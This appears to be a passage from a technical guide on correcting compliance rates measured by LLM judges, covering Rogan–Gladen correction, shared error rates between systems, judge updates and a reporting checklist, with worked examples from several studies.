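Reusing one set of error rates for several chatbots saves labels, but it assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives what happens if it isn't. Suppose the developer measures the error rates on system B and applies them to system A. In large samples, the error in A's corrected rate is

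( t_A(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − t_A)(Sp_A − Sp_B) ) / J_B

For example, suppose an old and a new chatbot both have a true compliance rate of 60%. The judge's specificity is 0.25 on the old chatbot but 0.20 on the new one, perhaps because the new chatbot's violations sound more careful. If the new chatbot's reported rate is corrected with the judge's error rates on the old one, the result is 69.5%. The five-point drop in specificity makes compliance appear to have improved by almost ten points.

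Sharing error rates also can't fix a comparison that points the wrong way. If both systems use the same values, the corrected difference is

t_A − t_B = (r_A − r_B) / J

This only magnifies the difference that the judge reported.

#### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoned through each question. Two judges then read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, and Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors.

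The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, when Mistral Large was the judge. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
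| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the raw verdicts favoured Qwen. Correcting them with shared error rates gave Qwen a 33-point lead with high confidence. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts provided little information for any correction. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead using no more labels than the shared method, but its interval missed the true difference. When the verdicts are this uninformative, PPI++ depends mostly on the labelled sample, and an unlucky split of the questions may explain the miss.

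The mathematics result is more worrying because the warning signs were weak. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Using shared error rates still produced a clear lead for Qwen, even though the two models were practically tied.

#### Comparing J is not enough

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. But a judge can have the same J on two systems and different error rates. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 is more lenient toward a new chatbot, where its sensitivity is 1.00 and its specificity is 0.21. J is 0.21 in both cases, but if the new chatbot's true compliance rate is 60%, correcting with the old error rates would give 79%.

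Something similar happened with the study's engineering questions. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers, with an interval from 7 to 25 points. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This requires labels from both systems, so sharing the correction saves less labeling.

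### When the judge changes

An update to the judge can suddenly change its error rates. Huang's experiments showed that a model's answers can change even when its name stays the same. Dobi and colleagues fix the model version where the provider allows it and regularly retest the judge on examples labelled by policy experts. If the reported violation rate jumps, they run the judge again on the same posts and have experts check the posts that most influenced the result. If the judge caused the jump, they measure its errors again and recalculate the rates for the affected days.

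After updating the judge, the developer can estimate the new version's sensitivity and specificity by running it on texts that people have already labelled. This only works if the developer kept the texts and labels, not just the old sensitivity and specificity. The developer should run the same test after changing the prompt, or after rewriting the rule in a way that doesn't change the correct labels.

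### A gate that reported no defects

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chat assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with the cart or with confirming an order.

Their paper treats a defect as the positive class. In the terms used here, the gate reported 100% compliance, so the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes

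t = (1 + Sp − 1) / J = Sp / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula rescales the violations that a judge reports, so if the judge reports none, the corrected compliance rate can't be less than 100% for any judge that is better than chance. If Sp = 0.20 and Se = 0.99, for instance, the corrected rate is 105%.

A count of zero could still give an upper limit on the defect rate if the gate's specificity, the share of defective conversations it catches, were known. If that share were 20%, zero flags in 100 conversations would mean that fewer than about 15% were defective, with 95% confidence. But the gate did not use the judge's quality scores. It failed a conversation only when the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed check. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 220. Defects therefore went uncounted mostly because of a fault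 in how the software used the judge.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a gate with a specificity of 0.18 to 0.22 and a sensitivity of 0.95 to 1 reported 90% compliance, true compliance would be between 44% and 71%. They present this range as an illustration, not an estimate. Nobody had measured the sensitivity, and the specificity came from the share of recurring defect patterns that the gate caught, while the formula requires the share of individual cases. The test conversations also contained more difficult situations than ordinary traffic would, so the true undercount of violations is probably smaller.

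### Estimating many systems and judges together

Jain and colleagues tried to avoid labelling every new model in their study of feedback on student programs. For model i and judge j, the expected share of the model's feedback that the judge calls valid is

P_ij = g_i × v_j⁺ + (1 − g_i)(1 − v_j⁻)

where g_i is the true share of valid feedback from model i, v_j⁺ is the judge's sensitivity and v_j⁻ is its specificity. This is the same relation that leads to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns, and a computer searches for the values that fit best.

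The 196 shares can't determine the models' true rates by themselves, because the equation could produce exactly the same shares if every model's true rate were somewhat lower and every judge somewhat more lenient. The regression therefore also needs human labels. It penalises estimates that depart from the known rates of labelled models or from the judges' measured error rates, with the heaviest penalty on specificity.

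Six of the models had human labels, and labelling five of them took about 200 hours. Without any labels, the regression's largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points. With one labelled model, the regression did as well as the best voting method. With five, its error fell to 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote veto. Missing verdicts hardly affected the regression.

The 1.2-point "maximum error" is less impressive than it sounds because it is an average of six single errors. Each calibration used five models and left only one to test. Five of the six models also had similar validity rates, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each model's rate as the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average. The regression improves on that guess, but six models are too few to say how reliably.

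The correction also assumes that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, since errors could depend on task difficulty or on who wrote the feedback. The assumption failed badly on the biology questions in Fiedler's study.

### What a report should state

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting results from a judge. Adapted to compliance rates, with some additions from the other studies, it would include:

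- the reported rate, the corrected rate and the method of correction
- the judge's version, the prompt and the date of the test
- the number of complying and violating texts that people labelled, how they chose them and which system wrote them
- sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, for each system in a comparison
- the interval for the corrected rate and the sources of uncertainty that it covers
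- the number of outputs that had no readable verdict

In this section's example, the developer could write, "The judge passed 87.6% of 1,000 replies. On 290 complying and 290 violating replies from the same chatbot, its sensitivity was 0.96 and its specificity 0.25. The corrected compliance rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 75% that accounts for sampling error in both sets." If a second chatbot had a corrected rate of 65% and a similar interval, the developer could not tell which chatbot follows the rule more often.
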